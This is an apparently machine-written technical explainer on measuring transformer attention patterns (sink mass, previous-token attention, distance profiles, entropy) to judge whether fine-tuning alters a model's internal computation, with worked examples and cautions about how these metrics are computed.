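# Attention statistics as a test of whether fine-tuning changes a transformer's internal computation

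## The question, and what a reader needs to know about attention and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model, called the backbone, further on a smaller, targeted dataset. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant, to adapt a general model to medicine or law, or to make a model refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its backbone and starts with the same weights, but by the end of training it answers some prompts differently. This could be because its internal computation has changed, or because it does the same computation as before and only turns the result into different words.

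If fine-tuning leaves a model's internal computation unchanged, what researchers have learned about the backbone still holds for the fine-tuned model. But fine-tuning can change the computation behind one behaviour and not another in the same model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares backbones with their assistant versions by copying internal states from one run into another and recording where this flips a true/false judgment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of where the two models hold factual knowledge correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The internal direction that separates true from false statements was also very similar in both. The direction that governs refusal was different, and the backbone's refusal direction had limited effect in the fine-tuned model.

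That kind of study takes a lot of work. A much easier check is to run both models on the same text and compare where they attend, meaning which earlier tokens each one draws on at each point. To judge what this comparison could reveal, a reader needs to know fairly precisely what attention does and which weights fine-tuning changes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, and most language models now use a simplified version of it. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

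Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights at every position. Both add their output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream carries the results of earlier layers to later ones and does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

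If a prompt contains a passage and then a question about it, information from the passage can reach the answer only through attention, because MLPs can't move information between token positions. This is the main reason to look at attention first when a model starts to use its prompt differently.

### The attention equation

Every attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own contribution to the residual stream. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer (leaving out a normalisation step that models apply first). A head multiplies this vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then computes

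$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores at a reasonable size, because dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries. $M$ is the causal mask, which equals 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, so a position cannot draw on later text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the mask as an explicit term, as here, while Vaswani and colleagues describe the same operation in words.

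The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights in a row are positive and sum to 1. If the third token of a five-token text has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first three positions, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The fourth and fifth positions get exactly zero, whatever their scores. Because every row sums to 1, a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others.

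The full table of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern. The output $h_i$ is a weighted average of the values, passed through a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and added to the residual stream at position $i$.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the QK part, determine where the head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$, the OV part, determine what it passes on from there. Changing $W_V$ while holding the head's input fixed therefore changes the head's output but leaves its attention pattern exactly the same.

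A head's attention pattern depends on its inputs as well as its QK weights. In layer 10, the input vectors $x_i$ include the outputs of the first nine layers. Changing an MLP in layer 4 therefore alters the queries and keys in layer 10, and with them the attention pattern, even if no head's QK weights change.

### What full fine-tuning and LoRA can change

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, including the token vectors at the start, all four matrices of every head, the MLPs and the unembedding. The update contains as many numbers as the model itself, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

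$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B C .$$

$W_0$ is $d \times k$, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $C$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. (The LoRA paper uses the letter $A$ for $C$, but here $A$ stands for the attention pattern.) For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, fine-tuning trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to its backbone when training begins.

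The low rank limits how each adapted matrix can change, but developers choose separately which matrices to adapt, and that choice matters more for the present question. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the MLPs. Many later users did the same, but *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the recent trend is to adapt all layers. Knowing that developers used LoRA therefore tells us little about which computations could have changed unless we also know which matrices they adapted.

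Suppose training touches just one kind of weight in just one layer, and both models then process the same text. The possible effects on attention are these:

| Weights trained | Attention pattern in the same layer | Attention patterns in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key | Can change | Can change |
| Value or output | Stays the same | Can change |
| MLP | Stays the same | Can change |

If a LoRA run adapts the MLPs in every layer and nothing else, the first layer's attention patterns must match the backbone's, apart from rounding. Any differences in later layers come through the residual stream.

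### Four meanings of "altered computation"

The claim that a fine-tuned model "computes differently" could be about routing, content, MLP processing or the final readout. Attention statistics are much better evidence about some of these than others.

A change in routing means that heads read from different positions, or from the same positions in different proportions. For example, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to follow preferences that users had stated earlier in a conversation, and found that the response tokens then put more of their attention on the stated preference. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also treats attention patterns as a measure of how a model routes information across tokens, and measures changes in its internal representations separately.

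A head can read from the same tokens with the same attention weights and still pass on different content, either because training changed its OV part or because earlier layers wrote something different at those positions. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) considers a model that takes both images and text, with training restricted to the value path for the image tokens. This leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. But multiplying a token's value by some factor $c_j$ gives the same head output as multiplying the attention weight on that token by $c_j$, since $A_{ij}(c_j v_j) = (c_j A_{ij})v_j$. Doubling a token's value therefore doubles its influence on the head's output without changing the attention pattern in that layer.

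Fine-tuning could also change the processing at each position. Heads might bring the same information to the last token of a prompt in both models, while retrained MLPs turn it into a different conclusion. Du and colleagues review earlier work that describes MLPs as a kind of memory in which models store facts, so fine-tuning could plausibly add knowledge there.

Finally, fine-tuning can change the readout, which here means only the unembedding's conversion of the final vector into scores. In the purest case, every internal vector up to the last layer is the same as in the backbone, and only the scores differ. This is "same machinery, different output" in the literal sense. Some models, however, use the same matrix to look up token vectors at the start and to score tokens at the end, so retraining their unembedding also changes the input to the first layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented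 but misread*, uses "readout" more broadly, for the whole path from representation to answer. That paper studied models that represent whether a human or an AI wrote a text but often fail to use this in their answers. In the two models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage through training, the weights responsible for the change in readout were in early layers. A changed readout in this wider sense can involve new routing.

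The statistics at issue all summarise the attention pattern:

- Previous-token attention is the average weight that positions give to the token immediately before them.
- Sink mass is the average weight on the first token, which many heads attend to heavily whatever it says, a habit that *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) traces partly to choices made in pretraining.
- The distance profile gives the average weight as a function of how many tokens back the attended position lies.
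- Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, from a single position to all visible positions equally.

All of these statistics directly measure only routing. Changes to content or to the MLPs may show up indirectly, if they alter the attention patterns of later layers enough. A change confined to the readout does not affect the statistics.

### Two rival hypotheses

The comparison is attractive because there are two opposed views of what fine-tuning does, and they seem to predict opposite results.

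On one view, fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge intact and mainly changes which parts of the prompt it attends to, for example by making it attend more to the instruction. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, state this as background, writing that supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts with the desired responses) "primarily recalibrates attention patterns" and shifts the style of the output. They take the claim from papers published between 2022 and 2024 and do not test it, since they measure weights and internal vectors. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, defend a narrower version for one behaviour, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They argue that the heads responsible already exist before later training, which changes when and how strongly the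 model uses them. Their evidence comes from swapping attention patterns between successive versions of a model.

The opposite view is that fine-tuning leaves attention mostly unchanged and acts on other parts of the model, most likely the MLPs. *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) draws this conclusion about a new fine-tuning method. In the one layer it plots, the fifteenth, attention to the first token fell clearly in two heads and only slightly, or hardly at all, in the others. The paper infers that the method works "through a mechanism distinct from attention-based modification". Attention statistics invite this kind of inference, in which a small change in the statistic is taken to mean that the cause lies elsewhere. One statistic in one layer is weak evidence for that conclusion, which is also in tension with the paper's description of the method as able to control attention head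 by head.

The Thinking Machines experiments are more careful, but they address a different claim. LoRA on the MLPs alone learned about as well as LoRA on all layers, while LoRA on attention alone did worse, even with about as many trained parameters (0.25 billion, against 0.24 billion for the MLPs). This is good evidence about which weights are worth training, but much weaker evidence about where the trained model attends, which Thinking Machines did not measure. An adapter on an MLP changes the input to every attention head in later layers, so some of its benefit could come from changing where those heads attend.

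## How to compute the four measures

All four measures come from the attention pattern $A$. The usual procedure is to compute a number for each row, average the rows to get a value for each head, and average the heads to get a value for each layer. The details of each step differ between papers, often even when the measure has the same name.

### One row, worked by hand

Number the tokens from 1 and take row $i$ of one head. Its sink mass is the weight $s_i = A_{i1}$, and its previous-token attention is the weight $p_i = A_{i,i-1}$. The other two measures use the whole row:

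$$D_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} (i-j)\,A_{ij}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\ln A_{ij} .$$

$D_i$ is the mean distance, the average number of tokens back that the head attends, weighted by attention. $H_i$ is the attention entropy, to which a weight of zero adds nothing. It is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. An entropy in nats is easier to interpret as $e^{H}$, the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if the head attended to them equally.

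Distance and entropy in their present form come from *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019). Vig and Belinkov computed both for every head of GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They took the entropy formula from a 2017 study of machine translation by Ghader and Monz.

Suppose the fourth token of a text attends to the four visible positions with weights (0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10). The last weight is on the token itself.

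- Sink mass is 0.60.
- Previous-token attention is 0.20.
- Mean distance is $3(0.60) + 2(0.10) + 1(0.20) + 0(0.10) = 2.2$ tokens.
- Entropy is $0.306 + 0.230 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.089$ nats (the terms are rounded), equivalent to an even spread over about three tokens.

Raising the sink mass to 0.80 and shrinking the other weights in proportion gives (0.80, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05). Previous-token attention falls to 0.10, mean distance rises to 2.6 and entropy falls to 0.708 nats. All three changes result from the larger sink mass, but someone comparing the two rows could report separate findings that the head has lost half its previous-token bias, attends further back and has become more focused.

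This is also what the softmax does when one score changes. If fine-tuning adds about 0.98 to the first token's score in this row and leaves the other three unchanged, the first row of weights becomes the second.

### Why one change moves all four

To see how the measures depend on each other, split the row into the first token and everything else. For $j \ge 2$, let $r_j = A_{ij}/(1-s_i)$. These are the remaining weights, renormalised so that they sum to 1. Substituting $A_{ij} = (1-s_i)\,r_j$ into the entropy formula gives

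$$H_i = -s_i\ln s_i - \sum_{j\ge 2}(1-s_i)\,r_j\,\bigl[\ln(1-s_i) + \ln r_j\bigr].$$

Because the $r_j$ sum to 1, this simplifies to

$$H_i = h(s_i) + (1-s_i)\,\tilde H_i, \qquad h(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s).$$

Here $h(s_i)$ is the binary entropy of the sink mass, which is the entropy of the split between the first token and the rest, and $\tilde H_i$ is the entropy of the renormalised weights. In the worked row, the renormalised weights are (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) before and after the change, so $\tilde H_i$ stays at 1.040 nats. The total entropy falls from $0.673 + 0.40 \times 1.040 = 1.089$ nats to $0.500 + 0.20 \times 1.040 = 0.708$ nats.

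The other two measures split in the same way. With tildes again marking values computed from the renormalised weights,

$$p_i = (1-s_i)\,\tilde p_i, \qquad D_i = s_i\,(i-1) + (1-s_i)\,\tilde D_i .$$

The first of these holds from the third position onward. In the example, $\tilde p_i$ is 0.50 and $\tilde D_i$ is 1.0 token, both before and after.

If the other weights keep their proportions, a larger sink lowers previous-token attention and raises mean distance, because the first token is the furthest one visible. The effect on distance grows with the length of the text. Suppose that at position 500, a head's attention to tokens other than the first goes back 20 tokens on average. Moving 0.10 of the total weight from those tokens to the first adds about 48 tokens to the mean distance.

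Entropy rises with the sink mass $s_i$ until $s_i$ reaches $1/(1+e^{\tilde H_i})$, then falls. That turning point is 0.26 in the worked row, but about 0.02 for a head that spreads the rest of its attention evenly over 50 tokens. In practice, a stronger sink will therefore nearly always mean lower entropy.

A comparison should therefore report sink mass, along with the other measures computed both on the full row and with the first token removed and the remaining weights renormalised. If the full-row measures differ between two models but the renormalised ones match, the sink accounts for the difference. Vig and Belinkov removed the first token in 2019 because it received 57% of GPT-2's attention on average and over 97% in some heads.

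Renormalised rows can be averaged with equal weight, or averaged after dropping those with a high sink mass, and the two results can differ. A row with a sink mass of 0.99 has only 0.01 of its attention left, but equal weighting counts it as much as a row with almost no sink mass. For their entropy figures, Vig and Belinkov therefore dropped tokens that put over 90% of their attention on the first token. In a comparison of two models, such a cutoff can drop different tokens from each, so both averages should include only the rows that pass the cutoff in both models.

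The alternative, pooling, adds up the remaining attention over all rows and divides once at the end. Each row then counts in proportion to $1-s_i$, and no cutoff is necessary. Vig and Belinkov's distance formula works this way. For entropy, the pooled version is $\sum_i (1-s_i)\tilde H_i \,/ \sum_i (1-s_i)$. Pooling has a weakness in comparisons, because a change in the sink changes how much each row counts. If the two averages disagree, the individual rows are worth checking.

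Removing the first token may also leave other sinks in place. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found sinks on word tokens with little meaning and no fixed position. Averaging the weights in each column of the attention pattern will show these sinks.

### From rows to heads and layers

For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and a text of $T$ tokens, average over the rows from the third onwards:

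$$\mathrm{prev}^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=3}^{T} A^{\ell,h}_{i,i-1}, \qquad \mathrm{sink}^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=3}^{T} A^{\ell,h}_{i1} .$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so in every head of every model its row has a sink mass of 1, an entropy of 0 and no previous token. In the second row, the previous token is the first token, so sink mass, previous-token attention and mean distance are all the same number, and entropy is a function of it. Neither row can help distinguish the measures. If the second row is kept, a head that always puts all its attention on the first token gets a previous-token score of 0.016 on a 64-token text and 0.067 on a 16-token text, instead of 0.

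Few published scores are computed exactly this way. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) averages the attention from each token to the one before it, including the second row. On sequences of random tokens, the two highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small were 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) and 2.2. Vig and Belinkov had earlier used 4.11 as their example of a head that focuses on the previous token in ordinary sentences, so this head's behavior doesn't seem to depend on the kind of text.

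The *head_detector* module in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, divides a head's attention to previous tokens by all of its attention, including the first row's. A perfect previous-token head therefore scores 0.9 on a ten-token text. The module's options to exclude attention to the first token and attention from each token to itself are off by default. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a "previous-token matching score" based on only one row per text, that of the last token in a synthetic sequence. Any of these is fine for comparing two models, but comparing a new score with a published one requires checking which rows the published score includes.

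Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, average sink mass over every row except the first, while *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) averages only over positions from 16 onwards. Starting later makes sense for studying how a head behaves once it has many tokens to attend to.

Chen and colleagues measure whatever token comes first, which in Llama-3.2-1B is a special beginning-of-text token and in the Qwen2.5 models is either the first word piece or a marker from the chat format. They compute one score per query head. Each query head has its own attention pattern, even though in many current models several heads share the same keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads per layer and only 2 sets of keys and values.

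The attention patterns for a long text can be too large to fit in memory. Storing all of them for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 4,096 tokens would take about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per attention weight. Chen and colleagues had an 8-gigabyte graphics card, so they kept only the averages of the first column from each layer and immediately discarded the rest. On a 128-token test, the results matched the full calculation to within one part in a million. The same method works for the other measures, since code can reduce each row to its entropy and mean distance as soon as the layer has run.

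In some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each head's softmax includes a learned score that absorbs attention but belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this kind of learned sink and found that it took most of the sink-like attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. It is best to report the learned sink's share next to the first token's, then renormalise the weights on real tokens before computing anything else.

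Averaging a measure over a layer's heads gives one number for the layer, but it can hide large changes in individual heads. If one head out of twelve drops from 0.90 to 0.30 in previous-token attention and the others stay the same, the layer's average falls by only 0.05. A plot with one cell per head shows such changes and takes no extra computation.

Averages over a whole model are even harder to interpret. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a model with half as many layers that was trained to imitate GPT-2. Average entropy was slightly higher in DistilGPT-2 (2.094 bits) than in GPT-2 (2.001 bits), but pairing each DistilGPT-2 layer with the GPT-2 layer at the same relative depth gave an average decrease of 0.007 bits. A fine-tuned model has the same layers as its backbone, so the layers are easy to pair and there is little reason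 to rely on a whole-model average.

### Sink rate

Gu and colleagues wanted one number for how common sinks are in a model. They compute a score for each head and count the heads that exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\alpha^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{\ell,h}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha^{\ell,h}>\varepsilon\right].$$

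$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is here the number of heads per layer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Their threshold is 0.3 and their texts are 64 tokens long. They say there is no principled way to choose the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and the result doesn't depend too much on the length of the text. The sink rate still tends to fall as texts get longer, and falls faster with higher thresholds, so they fix the length.

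A small part of this fall is arithmetic, because the sum includes the first row, which always contributes 1. At 64 tokens, a head therefore passes the threshold of 0.3 if its average over the other rows exceeds 0.289, while at 16 tokens it needs to exceed only 0.253. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts the metric to a different kind of language model, keeping the threshold of 0.3 but using texts of 16 tokens. Sink rates measured at 16 and at 64 tokens would not be comparable even between two transformers.

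The sink rate also discards information that a comparison may need. Ten heads with a sink mass of 0.35 have the same average as three heads at 0.95 and seven at about 0.09, but the rate is 100% in the first case and 30% in the second. Gu and colleagues measured a rate of 99% for the base version of LLaMA3-8B, which leaves almost no room for an increase, so fine-tuning could strengthen the sink in every head of that model and barely change the rate.

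Heads near the threshold also cause problems, because tiny changes can push them across it. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compressed three small models to 4-bit weights. They selected the 10% of heads with the highest sink mass before and after compression. The ranking of all heads hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.98), but 12% to 24% of the selected heads dropped out of the top group.

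Repeating the count at several thresholds is a sensible precaution. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) uses 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and finds the same overall trends at all four. A study should in any case report each head's sink mass alongside the rate, because the rate is calculated from it.

### The distance profile and a false peak at 100 tokens

Mean distance compresses a head's reach into one number, and this can mislead. A head that puts half its attention 1 token back and half 99 tokens back has a mean distance of 50, where it doesn't attend at all. The distance profile shows the whole curve. Its value at distance $d$ is

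$$P(d) = \frac{1}{T-d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{T} A_{i,i-d} .$$

$P(1)$ is previous-token attention with the second row included. However, the formula as written has two faults that can produce a spurious shape.

One distortion in the distance profile comes from averaging over different rows for different distances. Only late tokens have anything 50 positions behind them, and late tokens divide their attention among more tokens. In a 64-token text, a head that attends equally to all visible tokens has a profile that falls from 0.059 at distance 1 to 0.021 at distance 32, as if it attended almost three times as strongly to nearby tokens.

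The sink also distorts the profile. The first token is at a different distance from every row, so its weight appears at every distance, and it raises the average more at longer distances because fewer rows reach that far back. In the same 64-token text, a head that always gives the first token a weight of 0.60 adds 0.011 to its profile at distance 10 and 0.15 at distance 60, so the curve seems to turn upwards at long range.

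Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, sampled 30 positions in each text and recorded the attention from each to tokens at every fifth position from 5 to 100 back, averaged over all heads and layers. In every model, the curve dropped steeply and then levelled off, but it rose sharply at exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight was 0.0014 at distance 95 and about 0.040 at distance 100, more than three times the value at distance 5. In GPT-2, it rose from 0.0017 to 0.0156, and OPT-1.3B had a similar peak.

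Dangal and Shakya attribute the peak at distance 100 to the first-token sink, since the token 100 positions back was sometimes the first token of the text. They excluded that distance from their analysis. Their explanation is very likely right. If they sampled only positions with at least 100 tokens before them, 100 was the only distance at which a sampled position could reach the first token, which would account for how narrow the peak is.

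A peak this large requires about 4% of the sampled pairs to land on the first token, even if LLaMA's heads gave that token all their attention. Uniform sampling from texts of the full 512 tokens would land on it in only about one pair in 400, so many of the texts must have been much shorter, or the sampling must have favoured early positions.

Both faults disappear if every distance uses only rows from $d_{\max}+2$ onwards, where $d_{\max}$ is the longest distance of interest. All points on the curve then come from the same rows, and the first token is always out of range. With these rows, a head that attends evenly has a flat profile. The weights still shrink when the sink grows, so the renormalised version is worth plotting too.

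Dangal and Shakya list two limitations of their profile that also apply to many other profiles. Averaging over all heads and layers hides heads that attend over unusual distances. Part of the decline in attention with distance is also arithmetic, because each row's attention must sum to 1 however long the context is.

### Raw, normalised, top-k and fixed-window entropy

Entropy has more variants than the other measures, mainly because of the length of the context. A row with $N$ visible tokens can have an entropy of up to $\ln N$, so later tokens have more room for high values. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, define four versions:

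- Raw entropy is $H_i$ as above.
- Length-normalised entropy divides it by its maximum, $\ln N$, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
- Top-$k$ entropy keeps the $k$ largest weights, renormalises them and ignores the rest.
- Fixed-window entropy keeps a set number of positions (the first 256 of the context in their case) and renormalises.

None of the four removes the sink. The first token is always inside their fixed window, and in a head with a strong sink it is among the top $k$ as well. Applied to the worked row, with $k = 2$ and a window of three positions so that the example stays small, all four versions fall when the sink grows:

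| Entropy of the worked row | Sink mass 0.60 | Sink mass 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw (nats) | 1.089 | 0.708 |
| Length-normalised | 0.785 | 0.511 |
| Top-2 (nats) | 0.562 | 0.349 |
| First three positions (nats) | 0.849 | 0.537 |
| First token removed, rest renormalised (nats) | 1.040 | 1.040 |

Length normalisation is common. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) uses it to relate GPT-2's attention to how long people take to read each word, and *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) uses it to put models with different context lengths on one scale. But it removes the effect of length only for heads that spread their attention over all the available tokens.

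A head that always attends equally to the last four tokens has a raw entropy of $\ln 4$ at every position, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.50 with 16 visible tokens to 0.25 with 256. If a head instead attends equally to all visible tokens, its raw entropy rises with the number of tokens while its normalised entropy stays at 1. Real models have heads of both kinds, so context length affects both versions of the measure. Comparing the two models row by row on the same text greatly reduces this problem, because both models then have the same number of visible tokens in each row.

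The order of averaging matters for entropy too. Li and colleagues average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer and then compute the entropy of the result, whereas the tabular-model paper computes the entropy of each head and then averages. Suppose a layer has two heads, one that puts all its attention on the first token and one that puts all of it on the previous token. Each head has an entropy of zero, so their average is zero. The averaged pattern is split evenly between two tokens, so its entropy is 0.693 nats.

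Averaging attention patterns across heads before computing entropy never gives a lower value than averaging the entropies of the individual heads, and the gap grows as the heads differ more. If fine-tuning makes two heads attend to the same place, the entropy of their averaged pattern falls even if neither head has become more focused. Entropy per head is therefore the better choice for questions about what heads do. The order doesn't affect sink mass, previous-token attention or the distance profile, as long as the patterns aren't renormalised between steps.

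### What entropy does not measure

Entropy does not reliably show whether a head's attention is local or long-range. Vig and Belinkov found that entropy and mean distance correlated at 0.61 across heads in GPT-2, with the first token excluded. But the head with the longest mean distance (14.2 tokens, in sentences averaging 27.7) had one of the lowest entropies, at 0.41 nats. When a phrase occurred twice, this head attended to individual words in the earlier occurrence, so its attention was both distant and narrow.

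Li and colleagues show that the relation between a token's attention entropy and how far back it attends can reverse with the choice of entropy formula. While training Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, they compared the 20% of tokens in each response that had the highest attention entropy in layer 20 with the 20% that had the lowest. The high-entropy tokens attended much further back than the low-entropy tokens when the tokens were ranked by raw entropy, but slightly less far back when they were ranked by length-normalised entropy.

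Context length explains at least part of the reversal. Tokens late in a response can attend to more positions, which tends to raise their raw entropy, and more of those positions are far away. When Li and colleagues looked only at the first 512 tokens of each response, the gap in distance under raw entropy became much smaller. Under every definition they tried, fewer positions accounted for a given share of attention in low-entropy tokens. Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, so distance needs a separate measure.

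Sinks make low entropy ambiguous in another way. Dangal and Shakya report that the average entropy in OPT-1.3B falls from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, and interpret the decline as gradual refinement. By the decomposition above, a row with 0.89 of its attention on the first token and the rest spread evenly over 55 others also has an entropy of 0.79 nats. A head with such rows would be mostly idle and otherwise diffuse, which doesn't fit that interpretation. The decline may well reflect real focusing, but checking this requires the renormalised entropy.

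Attention entropy also does not track a model's uncertainty about its next token, which is the entropy of the model's probabilities over its vocabulary. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between the two entropies over 97,995 response tokens, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" were often hard to predict even when attention was concentrated, while "divide" and "minus" tended to be predictable with diffuse attention.

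These figures come from one layer with its heads averaged, and a single head might well show a closer relation. Still, if fine-tuning makes a model more confident in its answers, there is no reason to assume its attention has also become more focused.

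## What produces previous-token attention and the first-token sink in a pretrained model

The survival of an attention pattern through fine-tuning is informative only if there was reason to expect the pattern to change, and that depends on what produces it. Previous-token attention and the first-token sink both come from mechanisms that work on almost any text, though researchers disagree about why models develop the sink.

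### How a head finds the previous token

The dot product of a query and a key depends only on the two vectors, so it can reflect the distance between two tokens only if the vectors contain information about position. GPT-2 provides this information by adding a learned vector for each position to the vector of the token there. A head can then learn to match queries that contain the vector for position 12 with keys that contain the vector for position 11, and do the same for every other pair of neighbouring positions.

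Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by $g_m$ radians per token. In the standard setting the fastest pair turns 1 radian per token and the slowest about one ten-thousandth of a radian. The score for a token $d$ positions back, before scaling, is

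$$\sum_m \lVert q_i^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_{i-d}^{(m)}\rVert\,\cos\left(\varphi_m + g_m d\right),$$

where $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the key's arrow to the query's arrow before rotation. If a head's weights make $\varphi_m$ equal to $-g_m$ for every token, the cosine becomes $\cos(g_m(d-1))$, which is highest at $d = 1$.

The fastest pair separates neighbours well. Its cosine is 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it, and −0.42 for the token three back. But this pair completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so the token 45 back also has a cosine of nearly 1. The second-fastest pair, which turns about 0.93 radians per token in Gemma 7B, has a cosine of −0.99 for that token. A few fast pairs together can therefore single out the previous token, while the slowest pairs hardly change over such distances.

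Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that a head with RoPE can make this previous-token pattern arbitrarily sharp and that a head without any position encoding cannot produce it. Their counterexample is a text that repeats one token, which gives every position the same key. In Gemma 7B, they found a previous-token head in the first layer whose weights closely resemble the construction above. It relies on the fastest pairs, whereas most of the model's heads rely on slow ones.

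Training has to build previous-token attention into the QK weights of particular heads, because RoPE does not favour nearby tokens by itself. Barbero and colleagues showed that with random queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance.

Some heads attend to the previous token only under certain conditions. Another first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token (the special beginning-of-text token). If 2% of the tokens in a text follow an apostrophe, this head's previous-token attention averages about 0.02. If fine-tuning destroyed this behavior, the change might not be visible even in a plot with one cell per head.

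### From previous-token heads to induction heads

Heads in later layers use what previous-token heads write. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, the induction head, which continues sequences that have occurred before. After [A][B] ... [A], it raises the score of [B]. Suppose "Amara Osei", with one token for each name, appears at positions 11 and 12 of a text, and "Amara" appears again at position 40.

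1. At position 12, a previous-token head attends to position 11 and writes into the residual stream that the token before "Osei" was "Amara".
2. At position 40, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, "Amara".
3. That query matches the key at position 12, because the key now includes the information about the preceding token.
4. The induction head attends to position 12 and copies "Osei" from there, which raises the score of "Osei" as the next token.

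The second head can attend to the token that came after "Amara" only because the first head has already copied information about "Amara" to that token's position. This takes two layers, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs but not in one-layer models. In this example the induction head attends 28 tokens back, so it contributes nothing to previous-token attention at position 40.

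Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two tests on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies the first test to Llama-3-8B. About 3% of the model's 1,024 heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98.

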